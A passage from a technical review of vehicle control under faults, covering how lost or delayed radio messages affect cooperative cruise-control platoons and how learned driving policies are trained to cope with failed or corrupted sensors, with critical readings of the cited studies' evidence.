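| Closed-loop simulation | Whether errors build up into a crash, over many repeated drives | Whether a real car with real sensors would do the same |
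| Live driving | Whether a fault makes this car fail in this place | How often it would fail on other roads or at higher speeds |

Guan and colleagues recommend supporting any claim about a driving policy with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other road users react. For sensor faults, the Munich results suggest using recorded data to quickly find the camera faults that severely disrupt the steering output, with little need to confirm each one on a road. Live drives are most useful for the faults with a moderate effect, since 9 of those 22 made the car fail. However, these camera results come from a single steering network, and the lidar results do not support the same approach because the car failed with three of the five perturbations that had looked mildest on recorded data.

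## What happens when messages between vehicles arrive late or not at all?

Cars that use radio messages to follow each other closely need larger gaps when those messages arrive late or not at all. If the losses are brief and random, a few extra metres are enough. Interruptions of several seconds are much harder to handle, and each of the usual remedies has a weakness. Most of this evidence comes from hand-designed controllers. DCT-MARL, a learned controller built for unreliable radio links, outperformed four alternatives in simulation, but its developers did not report how many messages were lost or prove any limit on its errors.

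### Why a radioed acceleration allows a smaller gap

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) uses only on-board sensors to hold a desired gap to the vehicle ahead. This gap usually grows with speed, so engineers describe it by the time headway, the number of seconds the car would need to cover the gap at its current speed. At 25 m/s, a headway of 1 second means a gap of 25 metres.

In the cooperative form, CACC, radio messages typically report the acceleration of the vehicle ahead about ten times a second. Vehicles that drive close together in this way form a platoon. Vegamoor, Darbha and Rajagopal reported in *A Review of Automatic Vehicle Following Systems* (2019) that only Japan had CACC in production at the time.

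The acceleration is useful because it gives an earlier warning than the gap does. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², the gap has shrunk by only 12 centimetres after 0.2 seconds, which a noisy sensor can easily miss. A radio message can report the braking at once, or even report the braking command before the brakes take effect.

Without radio, delays also add up along the line, because the third car can respond to the first only after the second has reacted. *Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Razzaghpour, Shahram and colleagues, 2021) simulated a line of 15 cars whose leader slowed from 20 to 15 m/s. The line took about 15 seconds to settle with ACC and less than 10 with CACC.

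A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes backwards. Suppose the first follower's gap is wrong by 1 metre. If the error shrinks by 10% from each car to the next, it is 35 centimetres ten cars later. If it grows by 10% instead, it is 2.6 metres, and in a long enough line it causes a crash.

Whether a line is string stable depends on how the cars choose their gaps. The 2019 review shows that if every car keeps a fixed distance in metres, on-board sensors alone cannot make the line string stable, because slow oscillations always grow. Adding the acceleration of the car ahead doesn't fix this if engines and brakes respond with any lag. Fixed-distance platoons therefore also need data from the lead vehicle, and a Californian demonstration in 1997 used this design. If the gap instead grows with speed, on-board sensors alone can make the line string stable, provided the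 headway is long enough.

### How much headway a lossy link costs

Vegamoor, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings*, calculated how long the headway has to be when some messages go missing. In their model, each car computes its acceleration command as follows:

command = K_a × radioed acceleration + K_v × speed difference + K_p × gap error

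The speed difference is the speed of the car ahead minus the car's own. The gap error is the actual gap minus the desired one. The three K values, called gains, set how strongly the car responds to each input. The car's actual acceleration follows the command with a lag τ: after τ seconds, it has made about 63% of a sudden change. For passenger cars, τ is typically 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. If γ is the share of messages that arrive, then:

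minimum headway = 2τ / (1 + γK_a)

With no messages, γ is zero and the formula gives 2τ, the known limit for ACC. The table uses τ = 0.5 seconds and K_a = 0.4, the values from the researchers' simulation.

| Messages that arrive | Minimum headway | Gap at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 s | 17.9 m |
| 90% | 0.74 s | 18.4 m |
| 50% | 0.83 s | 20.8 m |
| 40% | 0.86 s | 21.6 m |
| None (ACC) | 1.00 s | 25.0 m |

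Losing half the messages increases the minimum following distance by about 3 metres, and losing them all increases it by about 7. A controller that relies more on the radio benefits more from it but is also affected more when messages are lost. With K_a = 0.9, the minimum headway would be 0.53 seconds with a perfect link, 0.69 seconds with half the messages and still 1 second with none.

When a message is lost, the controller replaces the missing acceleration with zero, so for that moment the car behaves like one with ACC. Averaged over many drives, this has the same effect as receiving every message but giving the acceleration the weight γK_a instead of K_a, which is why the share γ appears in the formula.

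The formula also assumes well-chosen values of K_v and K_p. If they are too low, the car responds too weakly to slow changes in speed, and if they are too high, the lag makes it overshoot. In this model, the best K_v is (1 − γ²K_a²) / (2τ), which is close to 1 when few messages arrive, and Vegamoor and colleagues used 1.

The researchers tested the formula on six simulated cars. The leader braked at 9 m/s² from 25 to 16 m/s, and 40% of the messages arrived. The gap errors grew along the line with a headway of 0.75 seconds, which is enough for a perfect link, but shrank with a headway of 0.9 seconds. The researchers conclude that a platoon that loses messages can keep using cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) as long as it widens its gaps.

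String stability does not rule out a crash, because the theory applies only when no car reaches its braking limit. Vegamoor and colleagues simulated emergency stops from 30 m/s by six cars whose brakes differed at random. The cars kept a headway of 1 second, which would have made a line of identical cars string stable, but they collided in some runs. Over 10,000 runs with each system, collisions were rarer and less severe with cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) than with adaptive cruise control (ACC). The CACC runs had a perfect radio link, so they do not show how much of this benefit would remain if messages were lost.

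*Benefits of V2V Communication for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles* (2018) shows that data from several vehicles ahead lowers the minimum headway further. *Benefits of V2V communication in connected and autonomous vehicles* (Ma, Pagilla and Darbha, 2024) derives the minimum headway when messages arrive late, for cars that receive data from one vehicle or several. The averaging argument for lost messages works only for cars that receive data from one vehicle.

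### The same loss rate can mean very different interruptions

The formula depends only on the average share of messages that arrive, but radio losses tend to come in bursts, for example when a truck blocks the signal or too many vehicles transmit at once.

Suppose 10% of messages are lost. If the losses are independent, the chance that the next four messages after a lost one are also lost is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. If losses instead come in bursts that average ten messages, each lost message has a 90% chance of being followed by another lost one, and the chance of losing the next four is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

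At ten messages a second, losing five in a row leaves a car without an update for about half a second. This happens about once every three hours if losses are independent, but about once every 15 seconds if they come in bursts. The formula gives a minimum headway of 0.74 seconds in both cases.

Vegamoor and colleagues argue that their formula also holds for bursts of lost messages. They use the Gilbert model, in which the link switches at random between a good state and a bad one. But their proof multiplies averages from successive moments, which is only valid if each loss is independent of earlier ones, and in a burst it isn't. Their simulation doesn't show that the formula holds for bursts either, because its interruptions were short. One message in five still arrived in the bad state, so an unbroken run of losses averaged fewer than four messages.

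*Adapting Time Headway in Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control to Network Reliability* (Alsuhaim, Rayamajhi and colleagues, 2021) simulated ten cars that exchanged messages every 0.1 seconds and used their own sensors to estimate missing accelerations. The platoon coped well with independent losses, even at high rates, and with bursts of ten lost messages. Longer bursts required a longer headway, but this levelled off at bursts of about 300 messages, or 30 seconds, because the cars were then in effect driving on sensors alone.

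Given these results, the average loss rate alone is a poor measure of safety. The test for string stability was fairly coarse, though. It compared the cars' speeds over a whole drive, so long stretches of steady driving could hide a brief disturbance that grew from one car to the next.

### What a controller can do about a missing message

The simplest remedy is to keep using the last value received. This works for a very short time, because a car's acceleration rarely changes much in a tenth of a second. Alsuhaim and colleagues hold the value for up to 0.3 seconds. If the car ahead has released its brakes since reporting hard braking, the follower keeps braking unnecessarily, and the cars behind have to brake too. If the car ahead brakes just after reporting steady driving, the follower has only its own sensors to detect this, at a gap chosen on the assumption that radio messages would arrive.

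A second remedy is to predict the missing value. In the simulations by Razzaghpour and colleagues, each car's controller used the last reported speed of a silent vehicle ahead as its current speed. This fails when the silent vehicle brakes hard, which is when an accurate prediction matters most. If it brakes at 6 m/s², after half a second the predicted speed is 3 m/s too high and the predicted position is 0.75 metres too far ahead.

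The platoons still did well with 60% of messages missing. Razzaghpour and colleagues measured the difference in speed between the fastest and slowest car at each moment. In a line of 25 cars, this averaged 0.26 m/s with a headway of 0.8 seconds and 0.67 m/s with a fixed gap of 15 metres. Both designs did better than adaptive cruise control (ACC). A headway of 0.8 seconds is 8 to 16 metres at the speeds tested, so the fixed-gap cars were hardly any closer together. Their larger speed differences therefore seem to come from the rule for choosing the gap rather than its size.

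The losses in this test were independent, and each car had radar and listened to every vehicle ahead. Even at 60% loss, the chance of losing ten given consecutive messages from one vehicle is only 0.6%. The good result is therefore weak evidence of how the cars would cope with an interruption of several seconds.

Alsuhaim and colleagues base their prediction on sensors instead. After 0.3 seconds without a message, the car estimates the acceleration of the car in front from changes in the measured gap and relative speed. It smooths the estimate with a Kalman filter, which combines each new noisy measurement with a prediction from the previous ones. The filter made the estimates more accurate, but still less accurate than a radioed value. Smoothing also delays the signal, as in the earlier car-following example.

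The third remedy is to stop using radio and switch to ACC with a wider gap, but the cars have to open this gap after the messages have stopped. Alsuhaim and colleagues found that their platoon needed a headway of 0.5 seconds with a perfect link and up to 1.5 seconds with none. At 25 m/s, increasing the headway from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds requires each car to drop back 25 metres relative to the one ahead, so the last of nine followers has to drop back 225 metres relative to the leader. If the leader brakes hard before the cars have finished dropping back, some of the gaps will still be too short.

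To avoid waiting for a complete breakdown, Alsuhaim and colleagues adjust the headway to the longest recent burst. With L as the number of messages lost in that burst, their basic rule is:

headway = 0.5 s + tanh(L / 175) × 1 s

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1. The rule gives 0.56 seconds for a burst of 10 lost messages, 0.78 for 50, 1.02 for 100 and 1.44 for 300. If only a few messages arrive between long bursts, the rule multiplies L by 4 or 20, because these short recoveries are especially harmful. The cars share their measurements so they can all use the worst value in the platoon. Sharing also needs a working link, for which the researchers suggest a second radio channel or the mobile phone network.

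In a simulated drive where the link alternated between working and failing for about five seconds at a time, the adaptive platoon remained string stable, while a platoon with a fixed headway of 0.5 seconds did not. Closing the gaps too quickly after the link returned could cause instability or a collision, so the cars shortened their headways gradually, starting at the front.

Falling back to sensors also harms other traffic. Garg's doctoral thesis on connected vehicles in mixed traffic describes losses in safety and efficiency when cars switch to sensor-based control. A longer headway can restore some of the safety, but fewer cars then fit on the road. The ACC that cars fall back to may not be string stable in practice. Razzaghpour and colleagues cite road experiments in which lines of cars with ACC amplified disturbances.

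### What theory guarantees for hand-designed controllers

Acciani, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic String Stability of Vehicle Platoons via Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, designed a controller around the expected rate of message loss. It uses one rule when a message arrives and another when it does not. If a share p of messages goes missing, the controller multiplies the weight of each received message by 1 / (1 − p), so that on average the car behaves as if no messages were missing. At 80% loss, each received message counts five times as much as with a perfect link.

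A car that ignores four messages and overreacts to the fifth has the right average response but a jerky ride. Acciani and colleagues therefore chose the two rules to keep individual drives close to the average. In a simulation of 14 cars with a headway of only 0.25 seconds, disturbances still shrank along the line when 80% of messages were lost, and performance began to deteriorate at 90%. A simpler controller that held the last value it received did clearly worse, even though in theory it should have been string stable on average.

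The 80% loss figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the cars sent 100 messages a second and about 20 still arrived. Losses were independent, so the chance of losing any given run of 50 messages, or half a second's worth, was about 1 in 70,000. The test had the cars accelerate from rest to 17 m/s and did not include emergency braking. The controller also has to be set for the actual loss rate. If the link suddenly recovered, a controller still set for 80% loss would overreact to every message.

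A more general proof comes from Maass, Vargas and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic L_p string stability analysis in predecessor-following platoons under packet losses*. It covers controllers that hold the last value. Let λ be the average number of messages sent per second, α the probability that each one arrives, and h the headway. The platoon is string stable in expectation if:

λ > (1/α) × (c + 1/h)

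The constant c describes how strongly the platoon responds to errors in the radioed values. "In expectation" means the average size of a disturbance stays below a limit that does not depend on the number of cars. This is weaker than requiring the disturbance to shrink at every car in every drive.

The product αλ is the number of messages that arrive per second. If half the messages are lost, the cars can compensate by sending twice as many. A longer headway also helps, because it makes 1/h smaller. But if no messages arrive, no sending rate satisfies the condition.

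Sending more messages is not always possible. Alsuhaim and colleagues explain that radio messages collide more often when many vehicles share a channel, so a higher rate may increase losses. Maass and colleagues' advice therefore applies only if the network has enough capacity. Their condition also assumes that all the cars are identical and send their messages at the same moments, and that losses are independent, so it gives no protection against long bursts of losses.

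### DCT-MARL, a learned controller that chooses whom to listen to

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several controllers together, one for each vehicle. *DCT-MARL* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train a platoon to cope with both late and lost messages. DCT stands for "dynamic communication topology", meaning that each car keeps changing which other cars it listens to.

In one study, each car's network received two inputs to help it handle delay, in addition to the car's position, speed and acceleration. The first is the age of the latest message, which the car works out from a timestamp. A car travelling at 25 m/s moves 7.5 metres in 0.3 seconds, and with the message's age the network can learn to treat an old position differently from a new one. The second is the car's own previous command, which is still changing the car's motion because of the lag in the engine and brakes.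 Without this input, the network would have to infer the command's effect.

These extra inputs reduce the problem of hidden state without removing it. Xu and colleagues argue that they restore the Markov property, which would make a memory unnecessary, but the network still lacks some relevant information. The car issues a command every 0.1 seconds, so if a message is 0.3 seconds old, the car has issued about three commands since it was sent, and the network receives only the last one. The network also has no information about what the other cars have done in that time.

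To cope with lost messages, DCT-MARL learns which messages matter. During training, a separate network, called a critic, uses data from all the cars to estimate how good each possible action is. DCT-MARL uses these estimates to calculate how much one car's preferred action changes when a second car's action is taken into account. If the change is large enough, the method labels the second car's messages as useful to the first.

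The critic is not available on the road, so another small network learns to make the same judgement from the car's own observations. Gates then let through messages from a limited number of cars. The weight given to each car's messages halves with each position further away along the line. If a car receives messages from its two direct neighbours and the car two places ahead, the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

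If a message from one neighbouring vehicle goes missing, the car can use data from another. In the tests, the cars used data mostly from vehicles ahead, but also from those behind. The gates cannot help when interference blocks all the messages at once.

### How DCT-MARL performed

The test platoon had a leader and five followers on a simulated 1 km stretch of highway. The leader reproduced stop-and-go driving recorded on a Californian highway, and the cars sent messages every 0.1 seconds. Training lasted a million steps. The reward penalised errors in gap and speed, jerky driving and, most heavily, gaps below a safe minimum.

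Xu and colleagues compared DCT-MARL with four other controllers. DWOC is a conventional method that gives more weight to data from cars with a good radio link. D³PG uses single-agent reinforcement learning and also adapts to the quality of the link. DEC-MARL accounts for past commands but always uses data from the same cars. LEB-MARL learns which cars' data to use but doesn't account for the quality of the link.

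The error index in the table is the average squared error in gap and relative speed, so lower is better. The comfort score falls when acceleration changes abruptly, so higher is better.

| Controller | Error index, first follower | Error index, fifth follower | Increase along the line | Comfort, fifth follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWOC | 0.109 | 0.312 | 2.9 times | 0.302 |
| D³PG | 0.097 | 0.221 | 2.3 times | 0.548 |
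| DEC-MARL | 0.114 | 0.279 | 2.4 times | 0.505 |
| LEB-MARL | 0.103 | 0.221 | 2.1 times | 0.629 |
| DCT-MARL | 0.086 | 0.103 | 1.2 times | 0.775 |

DCT-MARL did best for every follower on both measures. Xu and colleagues call the error index a measure of string stability, but string stability requires errors to shrink along the line. With all five controllers, the last follower had a larger error than the first, so none achieved string stability by this measure, though DCT-MARL came closest.

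DEC-MARL and LEB-MARL each have roughly one of DCT-MARL's two main features, which are handling delay and choosing which vehicles' messages to use. Both did worse than DCT-MARL, which suggests that each feature is useful. This is only rough evidence, because the three algorithms also differ in other ways.

The bigger problem is that the test does not show how much loss or delay DCT-MARL can tolerate. The researchers simulated how radio signals fade with distance and behind obstacles, but did not report the resulting loss rate, the length of the bursts of loss or the range of delays. The six cars may have lost few messages because they drove in a close platoon, and Razzaghpour and colleagues put the range of such radios at 300 metres or more. There was also no test with a perfect link, so DCT-MARL might be a better controller under all conditions rather than one that copes especially well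 with lost messages.

The paper describes only one kind of simulated radio link, so DCT-MARL was probably trained and tested on the same kinds of message loss. Training it on short interruptions and testing it on longer ones would be more informative. The simulated cars were also identical, drove in a straight line and could brake at no more than 3 m/s², a third of the braking in the emergency test by Vegamoor and colleagues. Computing time is less of a concern, because each decision took about 6 milliseconds on a laptop-class processor.

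DCT-MARL has no stability guarantee. Hand-designed controllers have guarantees that specify acceptable loss rates and headways, although these guarantees cover only average behaviour and mostly independent losses. The proofs described earlier for small cruise-control networks do not supply the missing guarantee, because they cover a single follower rather than a line of cars with missing messages.

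### Other learned platoon controllers

DEC-MARL, the delay-aware method in the comparison, comes from a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues. According to Xu and colleagues, it treats the platoon as a group of agents that each observe only part of the situation, and made simulated platoons more stable when delays varied over time. Xu and colleagues attribute its weaker results in their own test to lost messages and its fixed communication partners. They did not test it with delay alone, the problem it was designed for.

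Controllers trained for a platoon of one size often do worse when cars join or leave. To avoid this, Jiang, Choi and Sun (2024), in *Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, give all the cars similar rules and have them pass messages along the line. Each car combines its own sensor readings with a message from the car behind and sends the result forward. It then combines that result with a message from the car ahead and sends a new message backward, so information from the whole platoon can reach every car.

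The equations for the "communication-aware" controller assume that every message arrives and travels the length of the line within a single time step, so despite its name, the controller does not account for a bad link. If each car could send only one message every 0.1 seconds, information from the leader would take half a second to reach the fifth follower. If each link independently delivered 90% of its messages, the leader's information would get through all five links only 59% of the time.

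The design of Jiang and colleagues could help when the link fails. Its network sets the acceleration by adding a correction to the output of an ordinary car-following model, which can work with on-board sensors alone. If messages stopped, the software could drop the correction and use the basic model alone. The car might then be closer to the vehicle ahead than the basic model would have allowed, so it would still need time to widen the gap.

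## Can a controller be trained to keep driving with a failed sensor?

A learned controller can keep driving with a failed sensor if its other inputs contain enough information and its training has prepared it to rely on them. Randomly withholding sensors during training achieves this in simple simulated tasks. Other methods reduce the harm from small errors or partial damage, but none covers every kind of fault. None of the studies below tested a full-size car.

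Retraining on damaged images, which helped the Munich car, teaches a network to get more information from a poor one. The methods in this section instead change which sensors' data the network receives during training, how strongly it reacts to small errors, how much weight it gives each sensor, or what information it starts with.

### Withholding whole sensors during training

A policy that always trains with every sensor may come to depend on all of them. If the camera fails, the lidar data may still show where the road goes, but the network has never steered by lidar alone.

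Sensor dropout turns off whole sensors at random during training so that the policy has to learn to drive without them. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (Liu, Siravuru and colleagues, 2017) used it with reinforcement learning in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The policy's three inputs were the car's own state (such as its speed and position), a laser scanner and a front camera. The researchers picked at random among the seven combinations that leave at least one input on. If all seven are equally likely, the policy drives without its camera three-sevenths of the time.

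Switching a sensor off also weakens the signals inside the network, because fewer terms go into each weighted sum. The method compensates by multiplying the remaining features:

scale = features from all sensors / features from the sensors still on

The camera supplied 87.9% of the features, so losing it multiplies the remaining features by 1 / 0.121, or about 8.3. An additional penalty discouraged the policy from choosing different actions with different sensor combinations, so that the car would not jerk when a sensor failed.

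Sensor dropout withholds whole sensors during training. Without it, the policy's performance dropped sharply when it lost the camera. Ordinary dropout, which switches off individual units in the network, helped less. The policy trained with sensor dropout could drive with both the camera and the laser scanner off, but the track had no obstacles or other cars, so the car's own position and heading were enough to follow the road.

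The test also assumed that the car had already detected the fault, because the scaling depends on which sensors are off. With all sensors on, the controller scored slightly lower at the end of training than one trained without withholding, but a later test showed no clear loss.

The study's best-known numbers come from a different test, in which the sensors worked but their readings had mild random noise. The noise lowered the score of the policy trained with withheld sensors by 9.8%, compared with 51.7% for a baseline. Training had included no noise, so this suggests some benefit against an unfamiliar fault. However, the baseline had a different design, with three single-sensor policies and another network that chose between them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

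In a cleaner comparison, *Sensor Fusion for Robot Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bohez, Verbelen and colleagues (2017) trained a small wheeled robot to drive up to a drinks can and grip it. The robot carried one lidar and received data by Wi-Fi from two more in the corners of its arena. A method called DropPath withheld the data from each remote lidar half of the time, but never the data from the robot's own.

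Using DropPath from the start did not work well. The researchers therefore trained a network with all three lidars, then trained it further to reproduce its original estimates of each action's value when some of the data was missing. They compared the results over 100 simulated starting positions:

| Lidars available | Without DropPath | With DropPath |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Better than a policy trained with one lidar | Almost the same |
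| Only the robot's own | Worse than choosing actions at random | About as good as a policy trained with one lidar |

The robot's own lidar worked throughout, and a policy trained on it alone did fairly well. The network without DropPath failed because it had never learned to drive using only that lidar. On the real robot, some laser beams did not reflect and registered as zeros, so the researchers also withheld 2.5% of individual beams in training. They give only a video of the real robot, with no measurements.

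### When a bad image is worse than none

A failed sensor may go blank or send wrong data. In *Towards Self-Supervised High Level Sensor Fusion*, Khan, Schön and Wenzel (2019) trained a steering network in CARLA on camera images and depth maps, which give the distance to each point in view. They blanked the depth map in 30% of training samples and replaced the camera image with one from a different moment in another 30%. Both inputs were correct in the remaining 40%.

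A small extra layer in the network condensed both inputs into a single number, which could represent the condition of the sensors, and passed it to the steering layers. The network had no label for which input was wrong. The table shows the steering error on recorded turns, measured in a way similar to squared error.

| Inputs | Clear noon, as in training | Rain at sunset, new to the network |
|---|---|---|
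| Camera and depth | 7.8 | 19.1 |
| Depth only, camera blank | 13.4 | 13.8 |
| Camera only, depth blank | 15.7 | 32.7 |

In clear weather, the simulated car completed its turns in all three conditions. Khan and colleagues did not train a network without the method, so its benefit is hard to judge.

In the rain, the network steered much better with a blank camera image than with a poor one. The depth map was still accurate, but the network had not learned to ignore the poor image enough. The blank image was also new to it, because training had replaced camera images rather than blanking them. Coping with one unfamiliar fault is therefore weak evidence that a network will cope with another.

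### How often to withhold, and what

The more recent *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), which studies perception rather than driving, varies which sensor it withholds during training. It keeps both the camera and the lidar in half of the training samples, removes the camera in a quarter, and removes the lidar in the other quarter. It trains the camera part of the network alone first, because a network trained on both sensors from the start tends to rely on lidar and make little use of the camera.

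*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) trains a robot's policy while withholding the input it currently relies on most. That input was vision in 51% of training steps, the robot's own state in 45% and the language instruction in 5%, whereas random withholding would pick each a third of the time. Vision's share of the policy's total dependence fell from 0.37 to 0.19 during the withholding phase but returned to 0.37 after it ended, and the researchers tested the policy in that final state. Any lasting benefit must therefore come from something other than lower measured dependence on vision.

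### Training against the worst small error

Withholding sensor readings during training prepares a policy for missing data, but a sensor can also keep working and give slightly wrong readings. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. This is the ordinary process described earlier with the addition of a set B(s), which contains the readings the controller might receive when the true state is s. If the true gap is 30 metres and the sensor can be wrong by up to 1 metre, B(s) contains every reading from 29 to 31 metres.

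An imaginary opponent, written ν, always chooses the most harmful reading in B(s). The controller acts on that reading, but the car still moves from its true position. The aim is to find the policy π that does best against this opponent:

maximise over π: min over ν of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r is the reward at each step, E is the average over possible drives, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

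This problem is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state, at least among policies without memory. A policy that partly acts at random can also beat every predictable one. They therefore look for a good policy instead of an optimal one, using a limit on how much the opponent can reduce the expected total reward:

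largest loss ≤ α × D

D is the most that any allowed error can change the policy's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant α is 2 × [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward.

The limit shows why steady actions help, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800. The total reward always lies between −100 and 100, so no opponent could cause a loss of more than 200. The formula gives a tighter limit than this only if D is below about 1%.

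In practice, training adds a penalty for actions that change too much. For a policy that outputs one definite action, such as a steering angle, it is proportional to:

penalty = sum over visited states s of the largest ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ for any ŝ in B(s)

Finding the worst reading ŝ requires a search at every state. The researchers use either a gradient-based search or a calculated upper limit like those in the verification tools described earlier.

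The tests of the method used simulated walking robots rather than cars. Each number in the table is the average reward over 50 runs. The version with the penalty uses the gradient-based search.

| Robot and training | No error | Random error | Most harmful error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged, ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| One-legged, with penalty | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Two-legged, ordinary | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
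| Two-legged, with penalty | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid, ordinary | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid, with penalty | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

The penalty helped a great deal against the most harmful errors. Random errors of the same maximum size did little damage even to the ordinary policies, so the penalty is less useful against accidental noise. It did not lower the reward on clean inputs in these tests, but with a different learning algorithm, that reward fell slightly in two of five tasks. Training directly on attacked inputs, a simpler approach, did far worse. When half of the training steps were under attack, the one-legged robot's reward on clean inputs fell to 174.

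A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), also trains the opponent by reinforcement learning. It presents the model as suitable for natural sensor noise as well as attacks. However, the model covers only errors within B(s). As with the error bounds in the earlier proofs, making B(s) wide enough for a dead or frozen sensor would leave the sensor's readings useless to the policy. Even a small B(s) makes the policy less responsive to real changes. A policy that responds almost identically to readings of 29 and 31 metres will also respond weakly when the gap really shrinks from 31 to 29.

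### Worst-case training in a simulated left turn

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied similar ideas to a left turn across oncoming traffic. The policy chose the car's acceleration from its own speed and heading and the distance, direction and speed of the six nearest vehicles. The opponent learned to cause collisions by planning small errors in these inputs over several steps. Training penalised the policy if the errors changed its actions too much or if its actions on clean inputs were risky.

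The table shows the share of turns completed without a collision. SAC is an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, and DARRL is an earlier method for training against harmful errors.

| Maximum error | SAC | DARRL | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| 0.03 | 35.4% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.05 | 6.5% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

The ordinary policy did best when the errors were smallest, and the new method was clearly better when they were larger. Oddly, both the new method and DARRL did better at 0.05 than at 0.03, which may have been because the opponent learned its task better in some conditions than in others. On clean inputs, the new policy was as successful as SAC but about 4% slower, averaging 12.57 m/s instead of 13.11 m/s.

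Fan and colleagues also tried random noise, which is closer to an accidental fault. They measured only how much the noise changed the acceleration command, not whether it caused crashes. The changes were smaller than with DARRL, but they acknowledge that such noise may not have severe consequences.

Constant interference can also make training unstable. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) therefore limits how often its opponent can act, on the grounds that real disturbances are infrequent. With this limit, the opponent has to introduce errors when they are most dangerous.

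### How much weight should each sensor get?

When two sensors give different readings, the policy has to combine them. Suppose a car is 0.2 metres from the lane centre. The camera measures this correctly, but a faulty lidar measures 0.8 metres. If the policy weights the two readings equally, its estimate is 0.5 metres, which is 0.3 metres too high.

A standard alternative is inverse-variance weighting, which gives each sensor a weight of 1 / (standard deviation)². If the camera's typical error is 0.1 metres and the lidar's is 0.5, the weights are 100 and 4:

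(100 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.8) / 104 = 0.22 m

If the sensors' errors are independent and average out to zero, no other weighted average has a smaller typical error than this one. But calculating it requires the correct standard deviation for each sensor's error, and the value supplied for a faulty sensor may be wrong.

| Stated standard deviation, camera | Stated standard deviation, lidar | Combined offset | Actual error |
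|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.5 m | 0.22 m | 0.02 m |
| 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.50 m | 0.30 m |
| 0.1 m | 0.05 m | 0.68 m | 0.48 m |

In the last row, the faulty lidar's reported precision is twice the camera's, and the result is worse than with equal weights. The combined estimate also appears more precise, because its calculated standard deviation is 1 / √500, or 0.045 metres, compared with 0.098 metres in the first row. A controller that uses this number to decide how cautiously to drive would be least cautious when the error is largest.

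### VG-SAF: learning where the data is damaged

VG-SAF, the policy that Tao and colleagues developed, learns to estimate reliability from artificial damage. It does this separately for each small region of the data, so mud on one corner of the lens need not cost the car its whole camera image. It works in five steps:

1. **Damage the training data and record where.** Software applies one of eight camera faults or five lidar faults. It also stores a mask, which gives each pixel a value M from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed).
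2. **Learn to predict unreliability.** One network interprets the camera image and another the lidar scan. For each point, they also output a variance V, which should be high where the data is damaged. The training target is V = V_clean × e^(αM), where V_clean is the prediction for the same point without damage. With α = 3, the target for a destroyed pixel is about 20 times the clean value, and for a half-damaged pixel about 4.5 times.
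3. **Turn down unreliable regions.** The policy multiplies the features from each region by e^(−ηV), where η is a learned number. If η were 0.2, a region with V = 1 would keep 82% of its strength and a region with V = 20 only 2%.
4. **Divide the weight between camera and lidar.** The sensor whose better regions have the lower variance gets more weight. Each sensor's share stays between 15% and 85%, so the policy never discards one completely.
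5. **Plan the waypoints** from the weighted features.

The researchers train the two perception networks first, then keep them fixed while the policy learns steps 3 to 5. The policy also outputs an overall uncertainty for its plan, which a vehicle could use as an alarm.

On the 36 CARLA routes described earlier, VG-SAF did better than TransFuser in all three conditions:

| Damaged sensor | Driving score, VG-SAF | Driving score, TransFuser | Route completion, VG-SAF | Route completion, TransFuser |
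|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 42.6 | 32.1 | 91.2% | 84.6% |
| Lidar | 44.9 | 36.4 | 92.5% | 88.7% |
| Both | 38.2 | 24.5 | 86.8% | 77.4% |

VG-SAF also had fewer or less serious infractions in every condition, so its lead did not come only from driving further. Each condition had only three runs, with a spread of 5 to 7 points between them, so the gaps for a single damaged sensor could partly be chance, though the gap with both sensors damaged is more convincing.

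It is less clear that the weighting caused the improvement. The paper compares the method only with TransFuser and simpler related models, none of which was designed for sensor faults. All the policies shared the same training data, but the paper does not state whether TransFuser also trained with the artificial damage. If it did not, some of the gain may come from training on damaged data, as with the retrained network in Munich. The paper gives no driving score with undamaged sensors, so it is unknown whether the method worsens normal driving.

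Tao and colleagues tested the weighting separately by switching it off in the trained policy. With about half of the data from both sensors damaged, the typical waypoint error was 1.3 metres without weighting and 0.3 metres with it. But this policy was trained with weighting, and one trained without it might have done better than 1.3 metres.

### Where the reliability estimates fail

The predicted variance rose to at least 3.2 times its clean level for 12 of the 13 faults. For a complete loss of the camera signal, it was 37.5 times higher. The exception was a colour shift, which raised the variance by a factor of only 1.1, so the policy gave the discoloured image almost full weight. The researchers did not test whether this fault harms driving, and a mild colour change may do little damage unless it affects something like a traffic light.

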